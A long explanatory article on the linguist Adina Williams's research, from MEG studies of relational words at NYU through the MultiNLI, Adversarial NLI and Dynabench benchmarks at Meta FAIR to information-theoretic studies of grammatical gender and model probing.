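# Adina Williams: from linguistics at New York University to research scientist at Meta FAIR

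## Doctoral training at New York University and the move to natural language processing

Adina Williams is a linguist and research scientist in New York at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the building and study of computer systems that handle human language, and came to it from the neuroscience of language. She did her doctoral research in the Neurolinguistics Lab at New York University (NYU) and received her doctorate in linguistics in 2018. According to Meta's *Adina Williams* page, she joined what was then Facebook AI Research in October of that year. The NYU lab lists her first position at Facebook as postdoctoral researcher.

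Her stated aim is to connect linguistics and cognitive science with NLP and AI. She uses what linguists know about human language to train and test NLP systems, and the statistical tools of NLP to discover new things about particular languages. She began combining these fields in her last years at NYU. In 2017 she published an experiment on how the brain responds to words that express relations, and she and two colleagues released a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs for testing how well computer models understand English.

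### Brain recordings with Liina Pylkkänen

Her interest in neuroscience goes back to her undergraduate work. When Potts and Alic (2022), in *Podcast episode*, interviewed her for a Stanford course that April, she confirmed that she had gone to NYU specifically to work with Liina Pylkkänen, who holds posts in linguistics and psychology there and became her doctoral adviser. (The social psychologist Andrei Cimpian, a later co-author, sat on her dissertation committee.)

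Pylkkänen's laboratory relies on magnetoencephalography (MEG). Active neurons carry small electric currents, which produce weak magnetic fields that extend outside the skull. MEG records these fields with very sensitive detectors. Fallon and Pylkkänen (2024), in *Language at a glance*, used it to study 36 English speakers as they read three-word sentences. The method is noninvasive and tracks brain activity by the millisecond. Researchers use the pattern at the sensors to estimate where in the brain the activity arose.

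Williams uses an example from Pylkkänen to explain what such a machine can be used to study. A person reads "boat" on a screen in some trials and "red boat" in others. The noun is the same, but the phrase stands for a more specific concept, which the reader has to form by combining two meanings. The experimenter looks for a difference between the fields in the two conditions. When the difference appears matters as much as whether it does, because a reader may take up to 400 milliseconds to process the word, first seeing the shapes of the letters, then recognising a word, then working out its meaning.

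A difference of this kind could reflect grammar or meaning, since "red boat" has more of both than "boat". Pylkkänen (2019) reviewed the two-word experiments and concluded that the early response in the left anterior temporal lobe, at 200 to 250 milliseconds, is conceptual. The clearest evidence came from experiments that varied how specific the concepts were.

Williams's own experiment concerned a different property of words, whether their meaning includes a relation to something else. A sister is always somebody's sister, whereas a boat need not be anybody's. Verbs very often have relational meanings. "Devour", for example, involves an eater and a thing eaten, and a listener has to use that information to work out who did what to whom. Earlier studies had linked this processing to a large area of cortex around the Sylvian fissure, the deep groove along the side of the brain, but differed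 on the exact location. Experiments with single words tended to find the effect towards the back, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, while those with sentences found it in the left superior temporal cortex.

Relational words often describe events too, so an apparent response to relations might be a response to events. Williams, Reddigari and Pylkkänen (2017), in *Early sensitivity of left perisylvian cortex to relationality in nouns and verbs*, separated the two by varying them independently. In invented examples, "sister" is relational but not an event, "storm" is an event but not relational, "murder" is both and "boat" is neither. Samir Reddigari, then the laboratory's manager, contributed equally with Williams, according to the NYU Neurolinguistics Lab's publication list.

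They ran two MEG experiments. The first used minimal noun phrases and also tested whether combining words made a difference. A region of the left inferior parietal lobe responded to relationality from 170 milliseconds, but not to whether the word described an event or to combination. The second used full sentences and varied whether the critical word was a noun or a verb. Relationality had an effect at a similar time, but in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, and again the effect did not depend on whether the word described an event, or on its part of speech. The three concluded that the brain picks up relational information before 200 milliseconds, even when the other participants in the relation are not mentioned, and that the surrounding language changes where this happens.

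The finding about timing is better supported than the one about location, because both experiments produced it. The claim about location rests on comparing the two experiments, which differed in their materials as well as in the amount of context. Recordings of this sort can show that activity in a region varies with a property of the words, but not that the region is necessary for understanding relational words. Evidence for that could come from patients with damage to the region, or from experiments that interfere with its activity.

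### A hiring search and a change of field

While Williams was doing this work, NYU began looking for a computational linguist who specialized in semantics, the study of meaning. The search committee asked for student representatives, and she volunteered, partly because she was curious about how such searches work. NYU hired Samuel Bowman, who went on to hold posts in linguistics, data science and computer science. Williams sat in on his natural language understanding class the first time he taught it. Bowman wanted semanticists to help with a large data collection. Williams was a semanticist and had handled a good deal of experimental data, so she offered to help. She told Potts and Alic that she then "just got hooked on it".

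The other reason she gives is that she preferred the faster pace of research in NLP, partly because of her personality. In neuroscience she could spend three years on one paper, worrying throughout that the experiment might fail or that she might stop believing in it, whereas in NLP she could test an idea quickly, publish and hear what people thought. Her account, given from memory several years later, makes the change sound more abrupt than it appears from her publications, since the MEG paper and the first draft of the inference data date from the same year.

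She also describes the two kinds of work as similar. In each, researchers vary the input to a system that nobody fully understands and use the output to learn about what happens inside. A neural network is easier to experiment on because researchers can cut a connection and see what breaks. But a brain works in a sequence that researchers can time, and she saw no straightforward counterpart to that in the language models of 2022. She says she carried over experimental design, including choosing a strong baseline for comparison and thinking beforehand about confounders, which are other factors that could produce the same result, though the dataset she built with Bowman turned out to have a confounder.

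### What the inference task asks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints an example from the instructions for an earlier dataset, in which the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field."

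- "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false. The premise settles neither the dogs' age nor their purpose, and the label is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment, which makes it a contradiction.

A sentence about two dogs running through a field contradicts one about two dogs sitting on a couch only if both describe the same dogs. Likewise, "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if the reader takes both sentences to be about one boat. NLI is therefore a looser relation than entailment in logic, and the quality of a dataset is limited by how well ordinary readers agree on how to interpret such cases.

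The instructions with the dogs came from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues had published in 2015. It quickly became a standard benchmark, a fixed set of test items used to compare models. All its premises were photo captions, which describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences, so SNLI had almost no examples about what people believe, what might happen or what should happen. The best models were also within a few percentage points of human accuracy, which made good models hard to tell apart.

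### MultiNLI

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, or MultiNLI, to fix both problems. The corpus takes its premises from ten kinds of American English. Two are face-to-face speech and telephone speech. The others are government documents, fundraising letters, the report of the 9/11 Commission, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, articles from *Slate*, Berlitz travel guides, short pieces on language from the magazine *Verbatim*, and fiction by writers such as Isaac Asimov and Agatha Christie.

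The team had crowdworkers, who are paid per item, usually online, to write or label examples, write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote three new sentences about the situation it described: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This design produced equal numbers of the three labels. The team wrote five versions of the instructions to suit the different genres, with a separate one for the 9/11 report because of its emotional content. In all, 387 people took part.

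Four more workers then labelled each pair in the test and development sets, and a pair received a final label if at least three of the five labels agreed. To encourage care, the team labelled one percent of these pairs themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus each time a worker's label matched theirs. One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", from *Slate*, and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Its final label is neutral, though one of the four workers chose entailment.

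Disagreement like that was common. All five labels agreed on only 58.2 percent of pairs, although individual labels matched the final one 88.7 percent of the time and only 1.8 percent of pairs had no majority label. The similarity to SNLI's figures, which are almost identical, surprised the team. They had expected the boat problem to get worse when the premises were abstract prose instead of photo captions.

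MultiNLI has 392,702 pairs for training, 20,000 for development and 20,000 for testing. The training data covers only five of the ten genres (fiction, government, *Slate*, telephone and travel). A model's "matched" score is based on new examples from those five, while its "mismatched" score is based on the other five and measures how well the model handles genres missing from its training data.

MultiNLI was harder than SNLI, as intended. Verbs such as "can" and "should" appeared in 28 percent of development pairs and verbs of belief in 19 percent, compared with less than one percent each in SNLI. The strongest of the three models the team tried, which compares the words of the two sentences before predicting a label, scored 86.7 percent on SNLI when trained on SNLI. When trained on MultiNLI, it scored 72.3 percent on the matched test and 72.1 percent on the mismatched one. Always choosing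 the most common label would have scored about 36 percent.

A public competition followed within months as the shared task of the RepEval 2017 workshop. Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, describe its one unusual rule, which was that an entry had to turn each sentence separately into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing the two. The organisers wanted to test how well a model represents the meaning of a sentence, and they thought that letting it align the two sentences word by word would make this harder to judge. Five teams entered. Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal had the best single model, which scored 74.5 percent on the matched test, and another team's combination of several models scored 74.9 percent. The organisers' baseline scored 67.0 percent.

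No entry did much worse on the mismatched genres than on the matched ones. Nangia and colleagues had not expected this, and took it as a sign that the systems had learned representations of meaning that worked reasonably well across genres, but another possible explanation, less favorable to the systems, emerged within a year.

### Guessing the answer without the premise

An NLI model is supposed to compare a premise with a hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues, including Bowman, trained a simple text classifier on only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. Without the premises, it should have done little better than chance if the data were clean, but it correctly labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI.

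The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. They could quickly write a contradiction by adding "no", "never" or "nothing", a neutral sentence by adding a reason or purpose that the premise leaves open, and an entailment by replacing a precise word with a vaguer one. The people writing SNLI may have learned some of these tricks from the example with the dogs, which changes dogs to "animals" and a field to "outdoors", and adds a stick for the puppies to catch. Williams and colleagues had noticed part of the pattern. In their development data, 48 percent of pairs with a negation were contradictions, and they suspected that their models were using this.

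Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently reached similar figures with a neural network instead of the simple classifier. On six of the ten datasets they tried, the network beat always choosing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. In the table, their MultiNLI scores are for the development sets and the other scores are for test sets. The last two columns show how the best of three complete models retrained by Gururangan and colleagues scored on all items and on the "hard" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

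| Accuracy (%) | Commonest label | Hypothesis only (Gururangan and colleagues) | Hypothesis only (Poliak and colleagues) | Complete model, all items | Complete model, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 86.5 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 77.0 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 64.4 |

MultiNLI comes out better than its predecessor, and Poliak and colleagues suggest that the variety of genres may have helped, but many of its hypotheses still contain clues to the answer. The drop on the hard items led Gururangan and colleagues to conclude that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, but the scores also show that the complete models were getting a good deal out of the premise. A model that relied only on clues in the hypothesis would fail nearly all the hard items, because those are the items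 such a model got wrong, and the complete models scored 64 percent on them.

The ten genres differ in their premises, but one pool of crowdworkers wrote all the hypotheses, and people who use "never" to contradict a travel guide will probably do the same with a fundraising letter. The simple classifier lost less than two points between matched and mismatched genres, about as little as most of the RepEval entries. The writers' consistent habits may therefore partly explain why those entries lost so little, though the scores don't show how much.

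The data is hard to repair afterwards, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a clue that the answer is one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues thought it better to balance such words across the labels, or to have a model flag formulaic examples during collection. Williams later helped to bring a model into the writing of examples with *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a response to near-saturated scores on MultiNLI.

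### Her defence of the task

None of this has led Williams to give up on NLI. When Potts and Alic asked her to defend it on linguistic grounds, she started with Wittgenstein and the long history in logic of work on propositions and entailment. She argued that NLI is the closest thing to those ideas that people with no training in logic can do reasonably well, which makes it one of the best-grounded tasks in the field. She added that this might be more of an aesthetic preference than a conclusive argument.

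Potts agreed with her but said that people need instruction before they can label entailments, whereas anyone can answer a question, so the labeling task is some way from ordinary language use. Williams also mentioned that her colleague Sebastian Riedel considers question answering and NLI basically the same because either can be recast as the other. She thinks something is lost in the recasting but has not identified what.

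Her defence of the task is compatible with the hypothesis-only results, which concern particular collections of examples. A harder problem for her position is that readers sometimes disagree about what follows from what, in ways that no instructions can prevent. She notes that people differ on whether a barbecue is a machine. Other disagreements come from ambiguous sentences such as "a cat is in every tree", which might describe one cat or many. She would like to use context to resolve ambiguities where possible and to measure the rest. A single majority label, as in MultiNLI, does not distinguish between these two kinds of ambiguity.

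MultiNLI was also only in English. Williams was, in her words, "a very middle author" of XNLI, a project led by Alexis Conneau that provided development and test examples in 14 more languages. It had no new training data, so researchers had to find ways to transfer what a model had learned from English or from unlabelled text. Hu and colleagues objected that XNLI's examples, being translations, still reflected the concerns of the people who first wrote them. They built a Chinese dataset from scratch, around topics that mattered to their Chinese annotators.

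Williams told Potts and Alic that they had described the problem well, and that nobody yet knew how large it was. She wants both translated datasets and datasets that speakers write themselves. Automatic translation can help a lot in measuring what a model can do in other languages, she said, but eventually somebody will have to pay people who know those languages, and she thought companies should do so.

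## Joining Facebook AI Research and building harder tests with Douwe Kiela

Williams had been at Facebook AI Research for three and a half years when Potts and Alic interviewed her in 2022. Facebook had by then become Meta, and she worked in the part of its AI group that does exploratory research rather than product work. She described the job as similar to an academic's. Most days she had project meetings, usually with another research scientist, an engineer, and an intern or resident. Wednesdays were free of meetings so that people could write and run experiments. She missed teaching, which was now limited to guest lectures and an occasional summer school course.

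Her colleagues were very interested in how people process concepts and speak, she said, but few knew the research on it. She would point them to psychology papers that could help them train or measure their models.

Williams worked with a colleague, Douwe Kiela, on a new kind of test. By 2019 RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored nearly 91 percent on MultiNLI, up from 72 percent for the best of the original models. GLUE, a benchmark made up of several language tasks, had saturated within a year of its release. Williams did not think these scores showed that models made inferences as people do, and she wanted another way to measure progress.

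### Adversarial NLI

The new dataset came out of Yixin Nie's internship at Facebook. Nie's model had done well in the 2017 shared task. Two other colleagues, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, had already made a filter for offensive chat messages more robust by having people try to break it. The group, which also included Mohit Bansal, applied the same idea to NLI.

In *Adversarial NLI*, a crowdworker received a short passage and one of the three labels, then tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the current model would misclassify. The worker then saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the label, with a third to break ties. Workers earned a bonus for each success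 the checkers confirmed. At the end of a round, the team trained a stronger model on the new examples and older data, then started again with new passages.

One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts it, but the model predicted entailment. In another passage, a rugby crowd chants the name of a goose that has run onto the field. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the passage, but the model predicted neutral.

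The team ran three rounds that produced 162,865 training examples and 3,200 each for development and testing. The last two rows of the table show RoBERTa's scores on each round's test set after training on all three rounds and the older datasets, first with the premises and then without them. Random guessing would score 33 percent.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
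| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Attempts that fooled the model, after checking (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| RoBERTa accuracy (%) | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa accuracy, hypothesis only (%) | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

The same RoBERTa model scored about 91 percent on MultiNLI. Scores on the new test sets are low partly because the sets contain only examples that fooled a model, and the BERT model from the first round scores zero on that round by design. But XLNet, which nobody had been trying to fool, also scored only 50.7 and 48.3 percent on the two later rounds. It did slightly better than RoBERTa on those rounds and worse on the first. This suggests that the writers had found some weaknesses specific to RoBERTa, but that most of the difficulty was more general.

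In the second and third rounds, giving RoBERTa the premise as well as the hypothesis improved its accuracy by less than three points. The team concluded that the examples were too hard for the model to do better than guessing from the hypothesis. That is plausible, but the guesses were still about ten points or more above chance, so the people writing examples to fool a model had left clues in the hypotheses. These clues differed from those in SNLI and MultiNLI, since a model trained only on the hypotheses from those datasets scored no better than chance on the new examples.

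The Adversarial NLI team published its test labels, which Williams and her colleagues had not done for MultiNLI. Researchers had to upload predictions to get a MultiNLI test score, and most reported results on the development set instead. Some of the Adversarial NLI team also felt that a closed test set treated other researchers as potential cheats, which Williams found reasonable. She liked that anyone could now alter the test sentences automatically and see how a model's answers changed, but a closed set gives more certainty about which model is better. She had no strong view and said she had gone along with whoever in each group did. Another drawback of publishing the labels is that they can end up in the web text used to train later models.

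In April 2022 she told Potts and Alic that the best scores were "high seventies-ish" after three years, much slower progress than on GLUE. She was speaking from memory and did not say which rounds she meant. The score on the first round alone was already 73.8 percent at the start, so the improvement could have been large or small.

The dataset was still in use in late 2026. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six small and medium-sized open models on its third round. The models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 with no examples in the prompt. The best score with examples was 66.84, by Google's Gemma 3 27B. These are macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the three labels and are not quite the same as accuracy. Perez and colleagues did not test the much stronger models that the leading companies sell, so their best score does not show the most AI could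 do by then. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) shows why researchers still find the dataset useful for small models. Replacing the text with a graph of its propositions lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI, but by 9 to 14 points on Adversarial NLI.

### Dynabench

Kiela wanted to use the method for more tasks, and he and Williams ended up leading the effort to develop Dynabench, a web platform for doing so. More than 30 people at universities and companies worked on it. Williams explained that researchers usually compete on a benchmark until it saturates, and then somebody spends a year building a replacement. On Dynabench, people would collect data continuously, so that a harder round would already be under way when models caught up with the last one.

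*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) started with four tasks: NLI, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. A visitor could type in an example, get the model's prediction immediately and see which words had influenced it most. Other people then checked the examples that fooled the model. The team hoped to attract linguists in particular, because crowdworkers were finding it harder to fool models.

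An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for a checked example in MultiNLI and $0.50 in SNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise as models improved, but thought the data would stay useful for longer. They conceded that scores from different rounds would not be comparable, but pointed out that machine translation researchers already worked with new test sets every year.

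Data collection was slower than the idea suggests, at least for NLI. The 2021 paper announced a fourth round in which writers would have to fool two different kinds of model at once, so that they could not exploit the quirks of one. Nie was still working on that round a year later.

The platform itself expanded more quickly. In *Dynaboard* (2021), Williams and Kiela worked with Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues to add a service that ran submitted models in the cloud and measured their speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy. Researchers no longer had to rely on scores that a model's makers reported. *Dynatask* (2022) then made it easier for other groups to set up their own tasks.

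In the April 2022 interview, Williams said that Dynabench would move by the end of the month to MLCommons, a nonprofit funded by Meta and other companies. She was excited about the move because it would free the tools from company restrictions, so people at Google, for example, could use them as easily as people at Meta. Anyone with an idea for a task could then bring it to a weekly meeting, where the engineers would say whether they could support it. Most tasks needed no new features and could start almost at once. Williams later worked with MLCommons on safety testing.

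### Whether adversarial data makes better models

People who are paid to fool a model may write strange sentences or keep targeting the same weakness. A model trained on their examples might get better at handling tricks but no better at ordinary language. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged this risk and cited evidence from question answering, where training only on adversarial data had made a model worse on ordinary questions. Training on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data avoided the problem.

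Their hate speech project gave some evidence on the other side. It used trained analysts instead of crowdworkers, and after four rounds the model scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. In *Adversarial NLI*, when the team replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa did about as well as before on those two benchmarks and much better on the adversarial ones.

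Three rounds might be too few for writers to cover many kinds of difficulty. Eric Wallace, an intern at Facebook, ran 20 with Williams, Robin Jia and Kiela for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten premises, all paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, and asked only whether or not each hypothesis followed from its premise.

Three groups of crowdworkers wrote 550 hypotheses per round. One group had no model to fool, another had the same model throughout, and a third had a model that the team retrained after every round. The team then trained RoBERTa on each group's data and tested it on roughly 1,000 new examples about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the authors wrote 680 of these, and five other NLP researchers wrote the rest, without a model to write against.

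After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Using an unchanging model also reduced errors, but by less. The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and a model that saw only the hypotheses was 69.7 percent accurate on them, compared with 75.4 percent on the ordinary ones.

For the first four rounds, however, ordinary data worked better. Adversarial examples also cost about twice as much, so somebody with a small budget would do well to collect ordinary ones. Over the full 20 rounds, Wallace and colleagues judged the adversarial data to be better value despite the cost. The best model still got 84.4 percent right, compared with 93.2 percent for people.

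The more serious limit is that the benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. All three kinds of training data gave similar results on MultiNLI and on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap between two sentences, and none improved on the starting model. The study's own test examples were not written to fool a model, so its results do answer the worry that adversarial data teaches a model only to handle tricks. They do not show whether such data makes a model better at inference in general. Wallace and colleagues hoped that using many more premises would lead to general improvement, but they did not test this.

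### Scrambled sentences

Williams also looked for weaknesses that human writers might not think of. With Koustuv Sinha, Prasanna Parthasarathi and Joelle Pineau of McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, she tested whether word order affected NLI models' predictions. (Sinha and Pineau were also at Facebook.) One MultiNLI hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants," which can be scrambled into "bars restaurants are There and to close boats." RoBERTa labelled the premise and hypothesis as entailment before and after the team scrambled both sentences.

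Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 scrambled versions of each example, moving every word in both sentences. For 98.7 percent of the MultiNLI examples, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one version. A program that picked labels at random would also be right at least once on practically every example, and Sinha and colleagues note that the measure approaches 100 percent as the number of versions grows.

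When RoBERTa had labelled an example correctly in its normal word order, it also labelled 71 percent of the scrambled versions correctly on average, usually with high confidence. Random guessing would get 33 percent right. Older kinds of neural network behaved similarly, as did models trained and tested on Chinese.

Two NLI experts who tried to label 200 scrambled pairs got 58 and 38 percent right. RoBERTa got all of them right, but only because the team had chosen pairs that it labeled correctly, which exaggerates the gap between people and the model. The better expert's score also suggests that the words alone often give a good idea of the answer.

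The experiment shows that a correct label on MultiNLI is weak evidence that a model has identified a sentence's structure. It does not show that the models ignored word order, because a model that did would have given every scrambled version the same label as the original. The right response to a scrambled sentence is also unclear. Such a sentence arguably has no meaning from which anything could follow, but the models had to choose one of three labels and could not reject the question.

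Training could change this behavior. Sinha and colleagues taught RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled text, and the share of examples with at least one correctly labelled scrambled version fell from 98 to 33 percent, with no loss of accuracy on normal sentences. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes adding an "invalid" label, and models trained with it rejected most scrambled examples. The original models could apparently have learned to use more of the word order, but their training gave them little reason to.

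Sinha and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2021 did not yet "know syntax" in a fully systematic and humanlike way. Their results cannot show whether the same is true of the far more capable models of 2026. The same caution applies to some newer criticism. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that models remain well behind people at inference across specialist subjects, but its evidence comes largely from tests of BERT, RoBERTa and other models of that generation.

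Williams later tested word order in models that combine language with images. She and her colleagues had recently finished a benchmark for this, Winoground, when she spoke to Potts and Alic. It uses pairs of descriptions such as "the grass is in the cup" and "the cup is in the grass", which contain the same words but match different pictures. OpenAI had just released its image generator DALL-E 2, and a member of that team was already trying the benchmark on it. Williams was impressed by the pictures but unsure how to score them. She said that if a model draws ten pictures and gets one right, people are amazed by that one and tend to overlook the other nine.

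## Statistical studies of gender in text with Ryan Cotterell and others

Alongside her work on tests for language models, Williams has used NLP tools to study human language. She regularly collaborates on this with Ryan Cotterell, who is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zürich, according to RegHorizon's *Prof. Ryan Cotterell*, and once spent time at Facebook AI Research. They have published together since 2019, and both help organise BabyLM, a challenge to train language models on no more than 100 million words. Several of their joint papers are about grammatical gender.

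Roughly half of the world's languages have grammatical gender, which sorts nouns into classes and makes other words change form to match. Nouns for people usually follow the person's gender, but many linguists have considered the gender of inanimate nouns arbitrary. The word for "fork", for example, is feminine in German ("die Gabel") and masculine in Spanish ("el tenedor").

### Whether gender is arbitrary

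Williams and Cotterell, with Damián Blasi, Lawrence Wolf-Sonkin and Hanna Wallach, tested this idea on 18 languages in *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019). They represented each noun's meaning by a word embedding, a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Spanish embeddings would have revealed a noun's gender, because masculine nouns tend to follow "el" and feminine ones "la", so the team used embeddings from English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Turkish, which don't assign genders to nouns. For the Spanish "casa", for example, they used the embedding of the English "house".

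For each pair of gendered and genderless languages, they used three quarters of the nouns to find the combination of the 50 numbers that correlated best with gender, then measured the correlation on the remaining quarter. To see how often a correlation as strong would arise by chance, they repeated the procedure 100,000 times with the genders shuffled.

The correlation was significant for 55 of the 90 pairings. According to the abstract, all 18 languages show it, but only 15 had a significant result with any of the five genderless languages. The exceptions were Croatian, Slovak and Ukrainian. The team suspected that it had too few nouns for these three. That may not be the whole explanation, since it had more nouns for Ukrainian than for Romanian, which did show a correlation.

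So the gender of common inanimate nouns is not completely arbitrary, at least in most of these languages. The method does not identify which meanings go with which gender. The 15 languages are also not independent confirmations, because all but one of the 18 are Indo-European and related languages had similar patterns.

### Gender and the choice of adjectives

A more controversial idea is that a noun's gender affects how people think about the thing it names. The cognitive scientist Lera Boroditsky and her colleagues reported that German speakers, whose word for "bridge" is feminine, described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives, while Spanish speakers, whose word is masculine, chose stereotypically masculine ones. Other researchers tried twice to replicate the result and failed.

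In *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020), Williams, Cotterell and colleagues looked for a related pattern in Wikipedia using mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, in an invented language with two equally common genders, someone who knows nothing about a noun has 1 bit of uncertainty about its gender. If knowing the noun's meaning lets that person guess correctly 90 percent of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the meaning supplies about 0.53 bits.

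The team calculated the same quantity with adjectives in place of meanings. They used a parser to find which adjectives described which nouns in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, then reduced each adjective to its dictionary form because its ending would otherwise have shown the noun's gender. They repeated the analysis with verbs that had the nouns as subjects or objects.

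Adjectives and gender were related in all six languages, but only weakly. The mutual information ranged from 0.02 bits in Polish to 0.07 in Spanish. For nouns that refer to people and animals, it was between 0.06 and 0.13 bits. Gender's relationships with verbs were also significant, except for indirect objects in one language. As a check, the team tested whether gender was related to whether a noun was singular or plural and, as expected, found no relationship.

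These results do not confirm the bridge experiment, because Williams and colleagues did not examine whether the adjectives were stereotypically masculine or feminine. They also stated that their findings did not address cause. Mutual information is symmetric, so it measures how strongly adjectives and gender are associated, but not whether one influences the other.

A third factor, the noun's meaning, could also produce the relationship. Suppose words for tools in some language tend to be feminine, and writers often call tools "sharp". "Sharp" would then tend to appear with feminine nouns even if gender had no effect on word choice. The 2019 study had made this more plausible by showing that meaning and gender are related.

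Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, a team that included Williams and Cotterell, tried to remove the influence of meaning. They trained a model to predict which adjectives describe a noun from its meaning and its gender, using Wikipedia in five languages. They then asked what the model would predict if every noun kept its meaning but had the same gender. In symbols, the probability of adjective *a* with the gender set to *g* is

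p(*a* | do(*G* = *g*)) = Σ p(*a* | *g*, *n*) p(*n*),

where the sum runs over all the noun meanings *n*. If gender itself affects the choice of adjective, setting every noun to feminine should give a different mix of adjectives from setting every noun to masculine. The table shows the size of the relationship in bits before and after this adjustment.

| Language | Meaning not controlled | Meaning controlled |
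|---|---|---|
| German | 0.526 | 0.00012 |
| Hebrew | 0.331 | 0.00080 |
| Polish | 0.545 | 0.00017 |
| Portuguese | 0.413 | 0.00017 |
| Spanish | 0.238 | 0.00005 |

The figures in the first column are several times larger than those from 2020. One likely reason is that the earlier team discarded rare adjectives. An adjective that occurs only once occurs with only one gender, so it seems to predict that gender perfectly.

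In the abstract, Stanczak and colleagues call the remaining relationship "near zero and insignificant". The effect is minuscule, as they say in their discussion, but "insignificant" is wrong, because in all five languages the result differed significantly from that of models trained on shuffled genders.

The design has a weakness that more text would not fix. The Spanish noun for "bridge" is masculine, so the model has to use other nouns with similar meanings to estimate how writers would describe bridges if the noun were feminine. If individual nouns can be identified from the numbers that represent their meanings, the model may attribute some of gender's contribution to meaning.

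One result raises some concern about this. The team repeated the analysis with meanings derived from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The Polish version agreed very poorly with people's judgements of word similarity. Controlling for such a poor measure of meaning should have left more of the relationship intact, yet the estimate was the lowest of all, at less than a millionth of a bit.

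Even so, the causal study means that the 2020 result is no longer good evidence that gender shapes how people describe things. The relationship between gender and adjectives exists, but meaning could account for nearly all of it. Gender might still have an effect in speech or for particular kinds of noun, and Stanczak and colleagues suggest looking at artefacts and body parts.

### Probing language models

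Williams and Cotterell also used mutual information to study what language models represent. Probing means training a small model, called a probe, to predict a linguistic property from a larger model's internal states. For example, a researcher might give BERT, a language model from Google, sentences containing the word "love" and train a probe to tell from the numbers BERT produces for that word whether it is a noun or a verb in each sentence. If the probe succeeds, BERT's states contain that information.

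But a powerful probe might succeed by learning the task itself, so many researchers preferred simple probes. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task, in which each word has a random label that the probe can only memorise.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, including Williams and Cotterell, argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) for using the best-performing probe, however complex it is. If the purpose of probing is to measure how much information a model's hidden states hold about, say, parts of speech, then the quantity to estimate is mutual information. A probe's error, measured in bits, is the uncertainty that remains once the states are known, plus an extra amount caused by the probe's imperfections. That extra amount is never negative, so a bad probe makes the states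 look less informative than they are, and the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate.

The argument has the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT. Different sentences almost certainly produce different states, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its states, which must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and suggested that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, though they did not define ease of extraction.

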